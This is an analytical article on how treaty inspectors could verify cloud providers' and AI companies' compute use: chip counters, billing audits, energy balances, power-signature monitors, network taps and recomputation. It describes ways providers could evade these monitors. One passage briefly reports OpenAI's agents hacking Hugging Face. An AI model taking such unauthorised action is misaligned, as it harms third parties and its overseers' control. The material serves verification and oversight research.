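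The industry's public and private views of the bill seem to differ. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. At the time, the bill was one of three chip security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill.

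Treaty inspectors could use location checks to confirm that 100,000 registered accelerators were still at a declared facility. But the checks would not show how the chips were being used, so inspectors could miss the training of a forbidden model there. The requirement in the committee's text also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help anyone inspect data centres in the US.

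### How far each provider could get

Protected counters would be very effective against a provider that cuts corners. They would correct a meter that undercounts and reveal use that nobody had labelled, and such a provider is unlikely to open thousands of chips to avoid this. Ansari thinks commercial cheats would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware and secure boot can largely address. But for now, the provider could reset the counters on an H100 with much less effort, so inspectors would have to treat today's readings as another of the provider's claims.

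A provider trying to deceive inspectors would be willing to attack the hardware. It could extract keys, tamper with counters or keep unregistered chips for the forbidden run. Inspectors could make this risky by registering each chip's public key when the chip arrived, reading every counter regularly and taking away chips chosen at random to examine. They would also need enclosures that clearly showed any tampering. Without those precautions, a signed receipt would show little except that the signer had the key.

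How far inspectors can trust the usage counters in a state-backed provider's chips depends a lot on who made the chips. If the host government has power over the designer or the holder of the signing keys, it can make every counter misreport in the same way, and opening a random sample might reveal nothing. If the chips came from a country that the inspectors trust, the host would have to attack them after delivery, one at a time or through a flaw they all shared. A government planning to cheat would therefore prefer to use chips designed at home.

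## What can independent auditors of metering and billing establish?

Until accelerators can sign trustworthy records of their own use, inspectors will depend largely on the provider's metering system. They could send independent auditors to test it, as banks, telephone companies and cloud providers already allow for other purposes. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems that are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. But counting accelerator-hours is more routine, and auditors could start with methods they already know.

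### An audit, step by step

Auditors would probably begin by listing everyone with permission to edit the metering software or the allocation log, and checking that an engineer who writes a change to the meter can't also approve it. They would then read the code that counts hours and compare the hash of the version they approve with the hash of the software running in the data centre. Ideally they would repeat the comparison on random days, because a provider could install the approved version just for the visit.

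Next, the auditors would run test jobs of known size. Suppose they rent 100 accelerators for ten hours through an ordinary-looking customer account. The usage records should show 1,000 accelerator-hours. If the records show 900, the meter missed a tenth of the use. Test jobs can also show how well the provider estimates FLOP. If a program performs 10^21 operations, the provider's estimate should be close to that number. But if the program runs at 80% utilisation and the provider assumes 40%, the estimate will be half the true figure.

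These tests work only if the provider can't recognise them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Metering software could likewise count the auditors' jobs correctly and undercount everyone else's.

The third step is to reconcile the allocation log with everything else that should agree with it. For the example provider's 100,000 accelerators, the accounts for April might look like this:

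| Use in April | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Rented to customers | 51.0 million |
| The provider's own jobs | 12.0 million |
| Idle | 5.5 million |
| Under repair | 2.0 million |
| No explanation | 1.5 million |
| Total available | 72.0 million |

At $2 an hour, bills for the rented time should total $102 million. Auditors would trace the bills to the bank statements and the general ledger, the company's master record of its money. If customers paid $120 million for accelerators at that price, the provider may have rented out 9 million more hours than it logged, which is more than enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

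The 1.5 million unexplained hours would be enough for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider hiding a run would be more likely to record the hours as "idle" or "under repair", so auditors need to test those categories too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, the example provider would replace 450 a year. To pass off a run of 10^25 FLOP as repair time, it would have to claim more than 15,000 hours, or nearly two years, for each replaced chip. Many faults don't require a new chip, so this comparison can't prove that the repair hours are false, but auditors could also ask for engineers' work orders.

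Sometimes the log lacks a detail that auditors need. *Value Delivered*, a usage page for a University of Chicago computing cluster, reports 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date. The cluster's scheduler recorded that each job used a GPU, but not which model. This record is enough to estimate roughly what the cluster saved in cloud fees, but it would be much less useful for a treaty, because a new GPU can perform several times as many operations in an hour as an old one.

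Finally, auditors would ask customers for their own records and compare them with the provider's. They should contact the customers directly, since a provider could supply false replies as easily as false invoices.

### What cloud assurance reports cover

Many cloud providers already pay accountants to examine their controls. The accountants write a SOC 1 report under American standards, or the same kind of report under the international standard, ISAE 3402. These reports exist mainly because customers have to produce accurate financial statements. If a customer's accounts depend on a provider's systems, the customer's auditor can read the report instead of visiting the provider.

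A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, an accountant might check a sample of changes to the billing software to confirm that a second employee approved each one. The Type 2 report would be much more useful to inspectors and could save them a lot of work in the first step of their own audit.

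But neither report certifies that any particular bill is right. The provider's managers write the system description and choose the control objectives, so they may leave out the metering system or some of the data centres. The provider's own training runs could also fall outside the report, because they don't affect any customer's accounts.

An audit of the provider's financial statements would not fill the gap. Financial auditors concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors, and a common cut-off is 5% of pre-tax profit. If the example provider made a pre-tax profit of $300 million a year, the cut-off would be $15 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses 6.9 million accelerator-hours, worth $13.9 million at $2 an hour. Auditors could therefore miss the entire run and still correctly conclude that the accounts were accurate enough for investors.

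### Telephone bills and electricity meters

British telecoms rules come closer to what a treaty would need, because they cover the accuracy of the bills themselves. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has required larger telephone companies to get independent approval for their whole metering and billing system, from the equipment that records a call to the final bill. Each company has to show how accurately it measures use, for instance by making test calls of known length and checking the charges. The body that grants approval then returns for further audits.

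However, the rules mainly protect customers from paying too much. They forbid a company to charge for more service than it provided. Treaty inspectors would worry about a company recording too little computer use, so they would need equally strict rules against that.

An outside body also approves the design of electricity meters, and seals show whether anyone has opened one. In Britain, a customer who disputes a reading can have an independent examiner test the meter. *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* (Mihoob, Molina–Jimenez and Shrivastava) pointed out that cloud customers had no comparable meter they could trust and had to accept the provider's figures.

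A treaty could require approved meters for accelerators too, but the legal tolerances would have to be much tighter. A British household electricity meter may read up to 3.5% low. The same error at the example provider would hide 31 million accelerator-hours a year, enough for four runs of 10^25 FLOP. Time is easy to measure, so a tolerance of 0.1% seems reasonable, and would hide only 876,000 hours. The harder problem is that the provider keeps changing its metering software. Auditors would have to approve each change to the parts that count hours, or their approval would soon apply only to software no longer in use.

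### What happened when outsiders measured cloud bills

In *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues tested cloud bills as customers. They rented machines from Amazon, Google and Rackspace and compared the bills with their own measurements. The study is more than ten years old, and the companies have changed their systems since, but it is still a useful guide to the kinds of mistake an honest provider can make.

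Charges appeared on Amazon's website an average of 6 hours and 23 minutes after a machine started. Google's took 2.2 days on average and 9.1 days in the worst case. In 9.1 days, the example provider would use up to 22 million accelerator-hours. A treaty should therefore require the provider to commit to its allocation log immediately, without waiting for the bills.

Jellinek and colleagues also found free computing time. They set up small machines that started quickly and sent frequent timestamps to a computer outside the cloud. When they told Amazon to shut the machines down 20 seconds after requesting them, 6 of 20 ran for about two minutes anyway, and Amazon charged for only three of those six. A cheat could hardly train a large model this way, because it would have to start accelerators about two billion times to collect the 69 million accelerator-hours needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

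Other errors included undercharges and overcharges. Amazon billed for 3.4% less network traffic than the machines had measured. Rackspace charged 36.3% too much for a storage drive, because a deletion could get stuck while the charges continued. Amazon's billing reports also sometimes disagreed with each other. Two machines that ran for two minutes were missing from one report but appeared as an hour's use in all the others.

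Some apparent errors had innocent explanations. In one test, machines performed up to 4.6 times as many storage operations as Amazon charged for. When Jellinek and colleagues read and wrote at random locations, the gap fell below 1%, which suggested that Amazon had been combining neighbouring operations and charging for them as one. Treaty auditors would need to run follow-up tests like this before accusing anyone of cheating.

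### Keeping a second set of figures

The comparison is useful only if the customer has separate evidence. Mihoob and colleagues distinguished between data that a customer downloads from the provider and data that it can collect independently. If customer 4417 downloads its usage figures from the provider and gives them to the auditors, the figures will match the provider's records even if both are wrong. Timestamps that the customer's machines sent to an outside computer would be much better evidence.

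Customers can measure some things quite accurately. Mihoob and colleagues intercepted the messages they sent to Amazon's storage service and could work out exactly how many bytes it would count. It was harder to work out how many hours of storage it would charge for. Amazon said in its documents that it checked stored data at least twice a day, but the experiments suggested that it checked only once, at a random time, and charged for the full 24 hours based on that check. A customer who deleted a large file just after the check would record far less use than Amazon did, even if both kept honest records.

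Differences over start and stop times should matter less for long training runs. In Jellinek and colleagues' tests, Amazon took an average of 30 seconds after launching a machine to report that it was running. If customer 4417 and its provider disagreed by 30 seconds about the length of a 24-hour rental, their figures would differ by 0.035%. Auditors could ignore gaps of that size and investigate larger ones.

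Two-sided accounting fails if both sides want to hide the run, because their false logs will match. It also can't be used for the provider's internal jobs unless the provider has a separate team keep its own records and that team is willing to contradict its colleagues.

### How many records to check

Auditors can't investigate every record, so they would choose some at random. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and auditors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

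1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

(1 − *p*) is the chance that a single check picks a true record, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* checks do. This assumes that the list is long and that auditors can recognise a false record.

A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 7.9% of the example provider's yearly computing. If 7.9% of the provider's records are false, checking 37 records at random gives auditors a 95% chance of finding a false one. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the share is about 0.8%, and auditors need about 375 checks for the same chance. Both numbers are small for a provider with billions of records. If auditors recognise only half of the false records they examine, they need about twice as many checks.

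Auditors should pick accelerator-hours at random instead of log entries. Suppose April's log has a million entries, and one of them covers a forbidden job that used 5.8 million of the month's 72 million hours. An auditor who picks an entry at random has a one in a million chance of choosing that job, while one who picks an hour at random and looks up its entry has an 8% chance. Financial auditors do something similar when they choose individual dollars at random, so that large payments are more likely to be sampled.

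Recognising that a record is false may be much harder than finding the record. An auditor can easily check that an entry has a matching invoice and payment, but this doesn't show whether 1,024 or 2,048 accelerators were running. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post about the organisations that issue website certificates, observes that auditors often draw their samples from evidence supplied by the audited company, which also pays for the audit. Under a treaty, auditors should draw at least some of their sample from what the machines are doing during the audit, while they can still look for other evidence.

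### Use that nobody wrote down

Auditors cannot find records left off a list by sampling from that list. If the provider deletes every entry for a forbidden run and all the other entries are true, *p* is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of detection however many records the auditors check.

Auditors can get around this by working in the other direction, choosing accelerators at random in the data centre and then looking them up in the log. If 7.9% of the accelerators on the floor were missing from the log, 37 random choices would again have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Auditors could also start from a list of customers' payments, or from the manufacturer's delivery records, and check that each item appears in the provider's records.

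This still requires a starting list that the provider doesn't control. Auditors who choose machines from the provider's floor plan won't visit a hall that the plan leaves out.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditors' job similarly. They have to confirm that the computing power they can see is going to the claimed uses, and that the company isn't using additional computing power they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development requires both checks, because a company could otherwise break the rules on hidden hardware. Billing audits can help a lot with the first check but much less with the second.

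### A proposal for compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald's August 2026 proposal, designed for American export controls, describes a version of these audits that could start within about a year. The audits would check how much computation a foreign cloud provider supplies to customers above some number of GPU-hours a quarter, in case the US ever makes such checks a condition of selling chips. The provider would calculate each customer's FLOP from its own logs, check the totals against its bills, and send the results and supporting records twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or to accredited auditors.

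The audit itself begins only after the provider has chosen the records, done the calculations and checked its own work. The reporting interval is also rather long for a treaty, since a provider could complete a 90-day run before it had to submit any report on it. No accreditation system for the auditors existed when Avellar and Grunewald were writing.

Avellar and Grunewald's "medium" rating for the method's effectiveness is a judgement, not an experimental result. It takes into account well-funded, state-linked buyers and companies that use intermediaries to evade the rules. They accept that companies could falsify documents, but argue that each check makes cheating more expensive and that the costs add up when regulators combine several. This is a good argument for an export regulator, which can accept that some cheats will get through, but it is less reassuring under a treaty, where one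 successful forbidden run might cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Disclosing what the computing power is for

Larsen and Dean's scheme, from November 2026, covers AI companies' internal use, which leaves no invoices for an auditor to examine. After a company had logged its work, software and staff would sort the jobs by whether they made AI more capable. The company would also estimate how many of its chips were idle, including spares and new racks not yet in use.

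The company would publish the result about every two weeks. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64% of computing power goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. The disclosure would also explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports, such as their financial disclosures. This could make directors much more careful about what they sign, although it would not stop an executive determined to lie.

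Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5% of the computing power in that category really belonged to capabilities research, the sample would have a 79% chance of including a mislabelled project. After two disclosures, the chance would be 95%. But readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's description, and Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

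They consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. Their diagram of the system marks seven possible attacks, most of them on the logging stage. They especially worry about two of these, using computing power outside the company and misclassifying capabilities work as something else. They think either could happen without anyone setting out to deceive, as staff gradually learn to do whatever makes the numbers look good.

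Larsen and Dean think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. To achieve that, auditors would need a trustworthy inventory of the chips and a reliable way to tell what each was doing, and they would have to find any computing power the company was getting from elsewhere. The 6% is a prediction about a system nobody has built, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

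Small errors could still add up if the provider published every two weeks. If the example provider could misreport 6% of its fleet indefinitely, it would have 6,000 accelerators to use as it liked. At 40% utilisation, they would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks, and no single disclosure would contain a larger error than expected. Auditors should therefore keep a running total of discrepancies and check whether they always go in the same direction.

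### Auditors who were fooled or kept out

The dummy servers alleged in the 2026 Super Micro indictment show why auditors should not rely on physical appearances. An auditor who only counted the machines and read their serial numbers would have found nothing missing. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, inspecting labels for signs of tampering, and comparing the credentials of everyone present with a list submitted beforehand. As a stronger check, auditors could turn on a randomly chosen machine and have its chips prove their identity by attestation.

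Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking the owner to hand over specific chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. For export controls, the owner would ship them to a place such as a nearby US embassy. Treaty auditors could make the same request for accelerators listed in the allocation log. A provider could keep a few real chips ready for visitors, but it couldn't know which ones the auditors would ask for.

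The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how badly an audit can go wrong when the auditor accepts documents from the wrong people. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The money was supposed to be in two Philippine banks, which said the documents showing this were false. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY went three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to have there, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

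A single letter to the right bank might have exposed Wirecard's fraud years earlier. Auditors of a cloud provider should likewise get payment records from banks and usage records from customers, using contact details they have found for themselves. They should also bear in mind that a government can be too quick to defend an important national company. In 2019, after the Financial Times had reported suspected fraud at Wirecard, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. No one has shown that the government had a secret plan to protect the fraud.

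Sometimes a government keeps outsiders from seeing auditors' files. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit companies listed in the US. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020, Congress passed a law that could remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if this continued. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In the first reports that followed, the board found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined.

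China gave way when refusing would have been expensive for its own companies. A treaty would probably need a similar penalty, such as losing the right to import accelerators, for a state that kept the auditors' evidence from inspectors. Even with such a penalty, a dispute could last much longer than a training run.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators unusually close access in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential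 information and ask for delays.

These arrangements suggest that AI companies can let outsiders see very sensitive work, although the assessors were not auditing computer use. But the companies still set the terms, and treaty auditors would need access that a provider could not withdraw if they found something awkward.

Auditors also need enough computing power of their own. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, so METR used AI to help read them. METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI agreed, but a company could have slowed the investigation by refusing. Auditors who have billions of usage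 records to check should check them on computers that the provider doesn't control.

In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors might start work before anyone had settled what they should check. An auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needed rules for auditors, partly so that careful audit firms don't lose business to careless ones. Careful firms could lose business in the same way under a treaty if providers chose and paid their own auditors. It would be better for the inspectorate to choose the auditors, pay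 them from a common fund and regularly replace them.

### What each provider could get past an auditor

Audits would work very well against a careless provider, which has probably never prepared convincing false explanations for what auditors would find. Test jobs would expose a meter that undercounts, reconciliation would turn up unlabelled internal jobs, and letters to customers would reveal some of the shell companies. The main danger is that the provider would hire an equally careless auditor.

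A deceiving provider could prepare for the audit by producing matching logs and invoices, identifying likely test jobs and recruiting the customer to help. It would have more trouble deceiving auditors who chose machines from the floor at random or got payment records directly from a bank. Each extra source of evidence would require more people to lie. But if the provider ran the job internally, recorded the machines as idle and involved only a few trusted employees, auditors might find nothing wrong with the books. They would need a live measurement, for instance of power or network traffic, to show that the "idle" machines were working.

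With its government's help, a provider could defeat most of the document checks in an audit, because banks and company registries would back up its story. Officials could also declare part of a data centre a military secret, or threaten to revoke a domestic audit firm's licence. Foreign auditors would be harder to intimidate, but they would still need visas, permission to enter and access to the files. Inspectors should give a clean report from a domestic auditor about as much weight as the state's own declaration.

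## Can inspectors check the records with measurements of their own?

Even if a provider's records pass an audit, inspectors may doubt that the machines listed as idle are actually idle. To check independently, they could meter the electricity, put sensors on individual accelerators, record the traffic on network cables, and rerun some of the declared jobs.

### Turning hours into electricity

The simplest check is to compare the hours in the allocation log with the electricity the data centre used. Suppose a busy accelerator draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and an idle one draws 0.4 kW. Customer 4417's 24,576 accelerator-hours on 3 March should then have taken about 34 MWh. For the example provider's April accounts, the expected total is:

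| Recorded use in April | Accelerator-hours | Power for each | Expected electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented or used internally | 63.0 million | 1.4 kW | 88.2 GWh |
| Idle | 5.5 million | 0.4 kW | 2.2 GWh |
| Under repair, switched off | 2.0 million | 0 | 0 |
| No explanation | 1.5 million | Unknown | 0–2.1 GWh |
| Total | 72.0 million | | 90.4–92.5 GWh |

If the accelerators recorded as idle had actually spent April training a model, the inspectors' meter would show another 5.5 GWh, about 6% more. Those 5.5 million accelerator-hours would supply 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, most of what a 10^25 FLOP training run needs.

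Inspectors have to decide how big a gap between the records and their own measurements is suspicious, as they do with material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant. Suppose the comparison has an expected error of 2% over a year. For the example provider, that is 17.5 million accelerator-hours, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would notice a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 7.9% of the year's hours, about 99% of the time. They would notice a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 0.8% of the hours, about 11% of the time.

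Those odds are slightly too high if the provider records the hidden hours as idle. Inspectors already expect an idle chip to draw 0.4 kW, so using it adds only 1.0 kW to the gap. The chance of noticing the larger run falls to 88%, and the chance of noticing the smaller one falls to 9%.

Inspectors can do better by checking shorter periods as well. A cheat who wants to finish quickly has to use more of the fleet at once:

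| Time taken by a hidden 10^25 run | Share of the fleet's hours | Chance of noticing it with a 2% error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.6% | Over 99% |
| 90 days | 3.2% | 48% |
| One year | 0.8% | 11% |

Separate meters for each hall would also help. If the provider has ten halls of 10,000 accelerators each, a year-long 10^25-operation training run would take about 790 accelerators. That is 7.9% of one hall, which would stand out if the whole run were there. The provider could spread the run across all ten halls, but chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, which is harder over longer distances. The extra meters would also produce more false alarms. If each hall had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given period, inspectors would have a 40% chance of at least one across the ten halls.

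A good meter can measure electricity to better than 2%. It is harder to know how much electricity an accelerator-hour should take, because different jobs draw different amounts of power. If inspectors assume 1.4 kW and the true average is 1.3 kW, their estimate will be off by about 7%, which could hide nearly all of a 10^26 run. Taking readings all year would not help, because the same mistake would affect every reading. Inspectors would need to measure real jobs on racks and at times they chose, so that the provider couldn't show them only the jobs that draw the most power.

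Inspectors would also need a meter on every source of power, including backup generators and any power plant on the site. An unmetered cable could supply a hidden run without affecting the comparison.

### Work booked to the wrong customer

Even a perfect energy balance can't show who used the electricity or for what. If a developer splits a training run among ten shell companies, the log correctly shows the accelerators as busy, and the meter reading matches the log. The two would also match if the provider recorded a training run as inference, which is the use of a finished model for tasks such as answering users' questions.

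The electricity meter can therefore help inspectors detect hours missing from the records, but it hardly helps them detect false descriptions of the hours that were recorded. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that any such total would be enough to prevent covert AI development, and wants evidence that can identify every individual piece of AI work. A treaty that only limits the size of training runs may not need that much detail, but inspectors would at least have to tell training from inference.

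### Telling training from inference

An accelerator's power draw changes thousands of times a second, and the pattern depends on what the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) studied this pattern on a single Nvidia H200. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a loop that senses changes in current from outside the wires, around the chip's power supply. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training and running 17 language models and doing 25 other activities, including sitting idle.

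Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. Training was recognisable mainly because it includes a step, absent from inference, in which the chip updates the model's parameters. The chip probably spends much of this step waiting for data from memory, so its power use dips.

The equipment might not need to be very sophisticated. Most of the useful signal was below about 20 kHz, and accuracy fell only slightly when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. But the probe doesn't detect steady current, so inspectors would still need an ordinary meter for the energy balance.

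Accelerators already report their own power use, but the provider could forge those readings and the chips' other counters, or replay readings from an approved job. To mislead an inspector's probe, the provider has to change what the chip does. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. If a large run slowed by the same amount, the 6.9 million accelerator-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP would grow to between 9.7 and 22.6 million.

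However, software that has learned from examples can miss new disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their detector on each of four disguises after showing it examples of only the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them, but only 48–88% for the other. An additional rule raised that to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, which inspectors couldn't do for a disguise they had never seen.

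### A monitor that has never seen a violation

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson taught the software only what the declared work looks like and had it flag anything else, instead of teaching it what cheating looks like.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an accelerator while it was idle, training or doing inference. In this experiment the operator had declared only idle time and inference, so all training was prohibited. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

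Kimpson also tested the software as a continuous monitor. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Because such a monitor is always on, an operator couldn't evade it by stopping a forbidden job when inspectors arrived.

The weak point is the reference recording from which the software learns what is normal. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording causes an obvious failure. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupt recording is much more dangerous. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors are making the recording, the software learns that training is normal. It can then miss hidden training and raise no alarms on declared work, so inspectors see no sign of a problem.

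Inspectors would therefore have to control the machine during the recording and be confident that they knew everything it was running. They would probably need new recordings whenever the provider introduced a new model or type of chip, and each recording would give a dishonest provider another opportunity to cheat.

Kimpson's results are impressive, but they come from one accelerator, and the operator in the tests did not adapt to the monitor. A treaty would probably also allow training below some limit, and the monitor would flag a legal run of 10^22 FLOP along with a forbidden one. It is therefore best suited to halls that the provider has declared inference-only. Elsewhere, inspectors would need another way to work out how many chips were training the same model.

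### One false alarm, multiplied by 100,000

If 100,000 accelerators each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or about three every second.

That estimate is based on a single alarm, so it is very uncertain. If alarms occur at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour. But even 290 an hour is nearly 7,000 a day, more than inspectors could investigate.

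Inspectors could instead look for many alarms at once. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds and each chip has one every 8.8 hours, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be giving a false alarm at any moment. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP would clearly stand out, with alarms on about 7,900 chips at the same time, and so would a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP, with about 790.

This works only if false alarms on different chips are mostly independent. A software update or a cooling fault could set off thousands of false alarms at once, and inspectors would have to learn what such events look like before they accused anyone. They would also need probes on most of the chips, or probes they could move without warning, because the provider can see which power cables have probes and could run a forbidden job on other chips.

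### Taps on the network cables

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that inspectors can record or hash it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system of taps for the cables that connect an AI data centre to the outside world. The design doesn't require a chip that both sides trust. It would work roughly like this:

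1. The provider routes every outside connection through a gateway. Physical monitoring of the site ensures that there is no other way in or out.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. If it needs random numbers for this, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines them. Neither side can choose the result.
3. A processor that the inspectorate trusts hashes the contents of the traffic.
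4. The hashes go to the inspectorate along a separate optical fibre. A passive optical splitter gives the provider a copy. The provider works out the same hashes itself and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
5. The provider keeps the original traffic, so the inspectorate has only hashes.
6. Later, inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The provider has to produce the matching traffic in a secure room and show that its declared jobs generated it.

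Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and each packet contains one token of a language model's answers. If the model's first answer is 120 tokens long and its second is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If inspectors challenge that hash, the provider must supply both questions and both answers. Inspectors can then run the model again, rebuild the 150 packets and check that they give the same hash.

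Storing everything would cost little compared with the data centre itself. Cankaya and colleagues considered a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and assumed a very wasteful format that uses 200 bytes per token. The provider would need to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a drive, this would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

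If the gateway hashed every packet separately, the inspectorate would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year. With one hash for every 100 packets, this would fall to 2 petabytes.

Checking could also take little work, since the usual sampling formula applies. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site produces. As with mailbox declarations, the provider can't prepare for the challenges, because it commits to the traffic before they are chosen. Inspectors can also recheck old traffic with better software, so a provider that cheats risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

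### Work that never leaves the building

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the site, but it doesn't directly detect the work. A provider that secretly trained a model would usually want to copy it elsewhere, and the file would have to pass through the gateway. The provider could instead keep the model and use it on the site, perhaps for research whose conclusions would fit in a short message.

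Inspectors could also put taps inside the data centre. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers can add them at different levels of an existing network. Taps on the links between accelerators could capture the data that chips exchange during training, which would be much better evidence of a hidden run. But these links carry far more traffic than the outside connections, so recording all of it would be difficult.

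Inspectors could also wipe the machines' memory. They would fill all of it with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces back to confirm that no space was left for anything else. A hidden run would lose its progress unless the provider had saved a copy beyond the inspectors' reach. Cankaya estimates in a working paper that filling the fast memory of a group of a few hundred accelerators would take tens of minutes. Filling storage drives would take hours, so inspectors couldn't do this often.

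### Running a job again

Recomputation means running a declared job again to see whether it gives the recorded result. It can show that the provider described the job truthfully. It also lets inspectors count the job's operations directly instead of guessing utilisation.

Suppose the provider says customer 4417 spent 24,576 accelerator-hours on a job that needs only 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the job should have taken about 13,900 hours. Either the customer used the hardware inefficiently, at 23% utilisation, or nearly 11,000 hours went to something else. Inspectors could ask for the customer's software and measure how efficiently it runs. If they can account for nearly all the available hours this way, few are left for a hidden job.

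Inspectors could check a training run by repeating only parts of it. A developer normally saves copies of a model during training, so inspectors can start from one copy and see whether they reach the next. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal stretches, each would take about 6,900 accelerator-hours to repeat. If the records for 5% of the stretches were false, repeating 60 stretches chosen at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. This would take 417,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.6% of the original run.

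Repeating a computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Accelerators add huge lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software, the number of chips and how many users' requests the system is handling together.

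If a language model gives two words almost the same probability, a rounding error may change which one it picks, and every later word may then be different. The hash of the new answer would not match the recorded hash, even though the provider was honest.

Inspectors could allow for small differences by checking whether the recorded answer falls within a range of plausible ones. But a dishonest provider can hide information within that range. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak in their design.

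Exact reruns would be safer. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference is already reproducible to the last bit with many fast systems if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. The treaty could require the provider to record these details, along with the random numbers the model used to choose its words. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that it says gives reproducible results with little loss of speed, however many requests it processes together.

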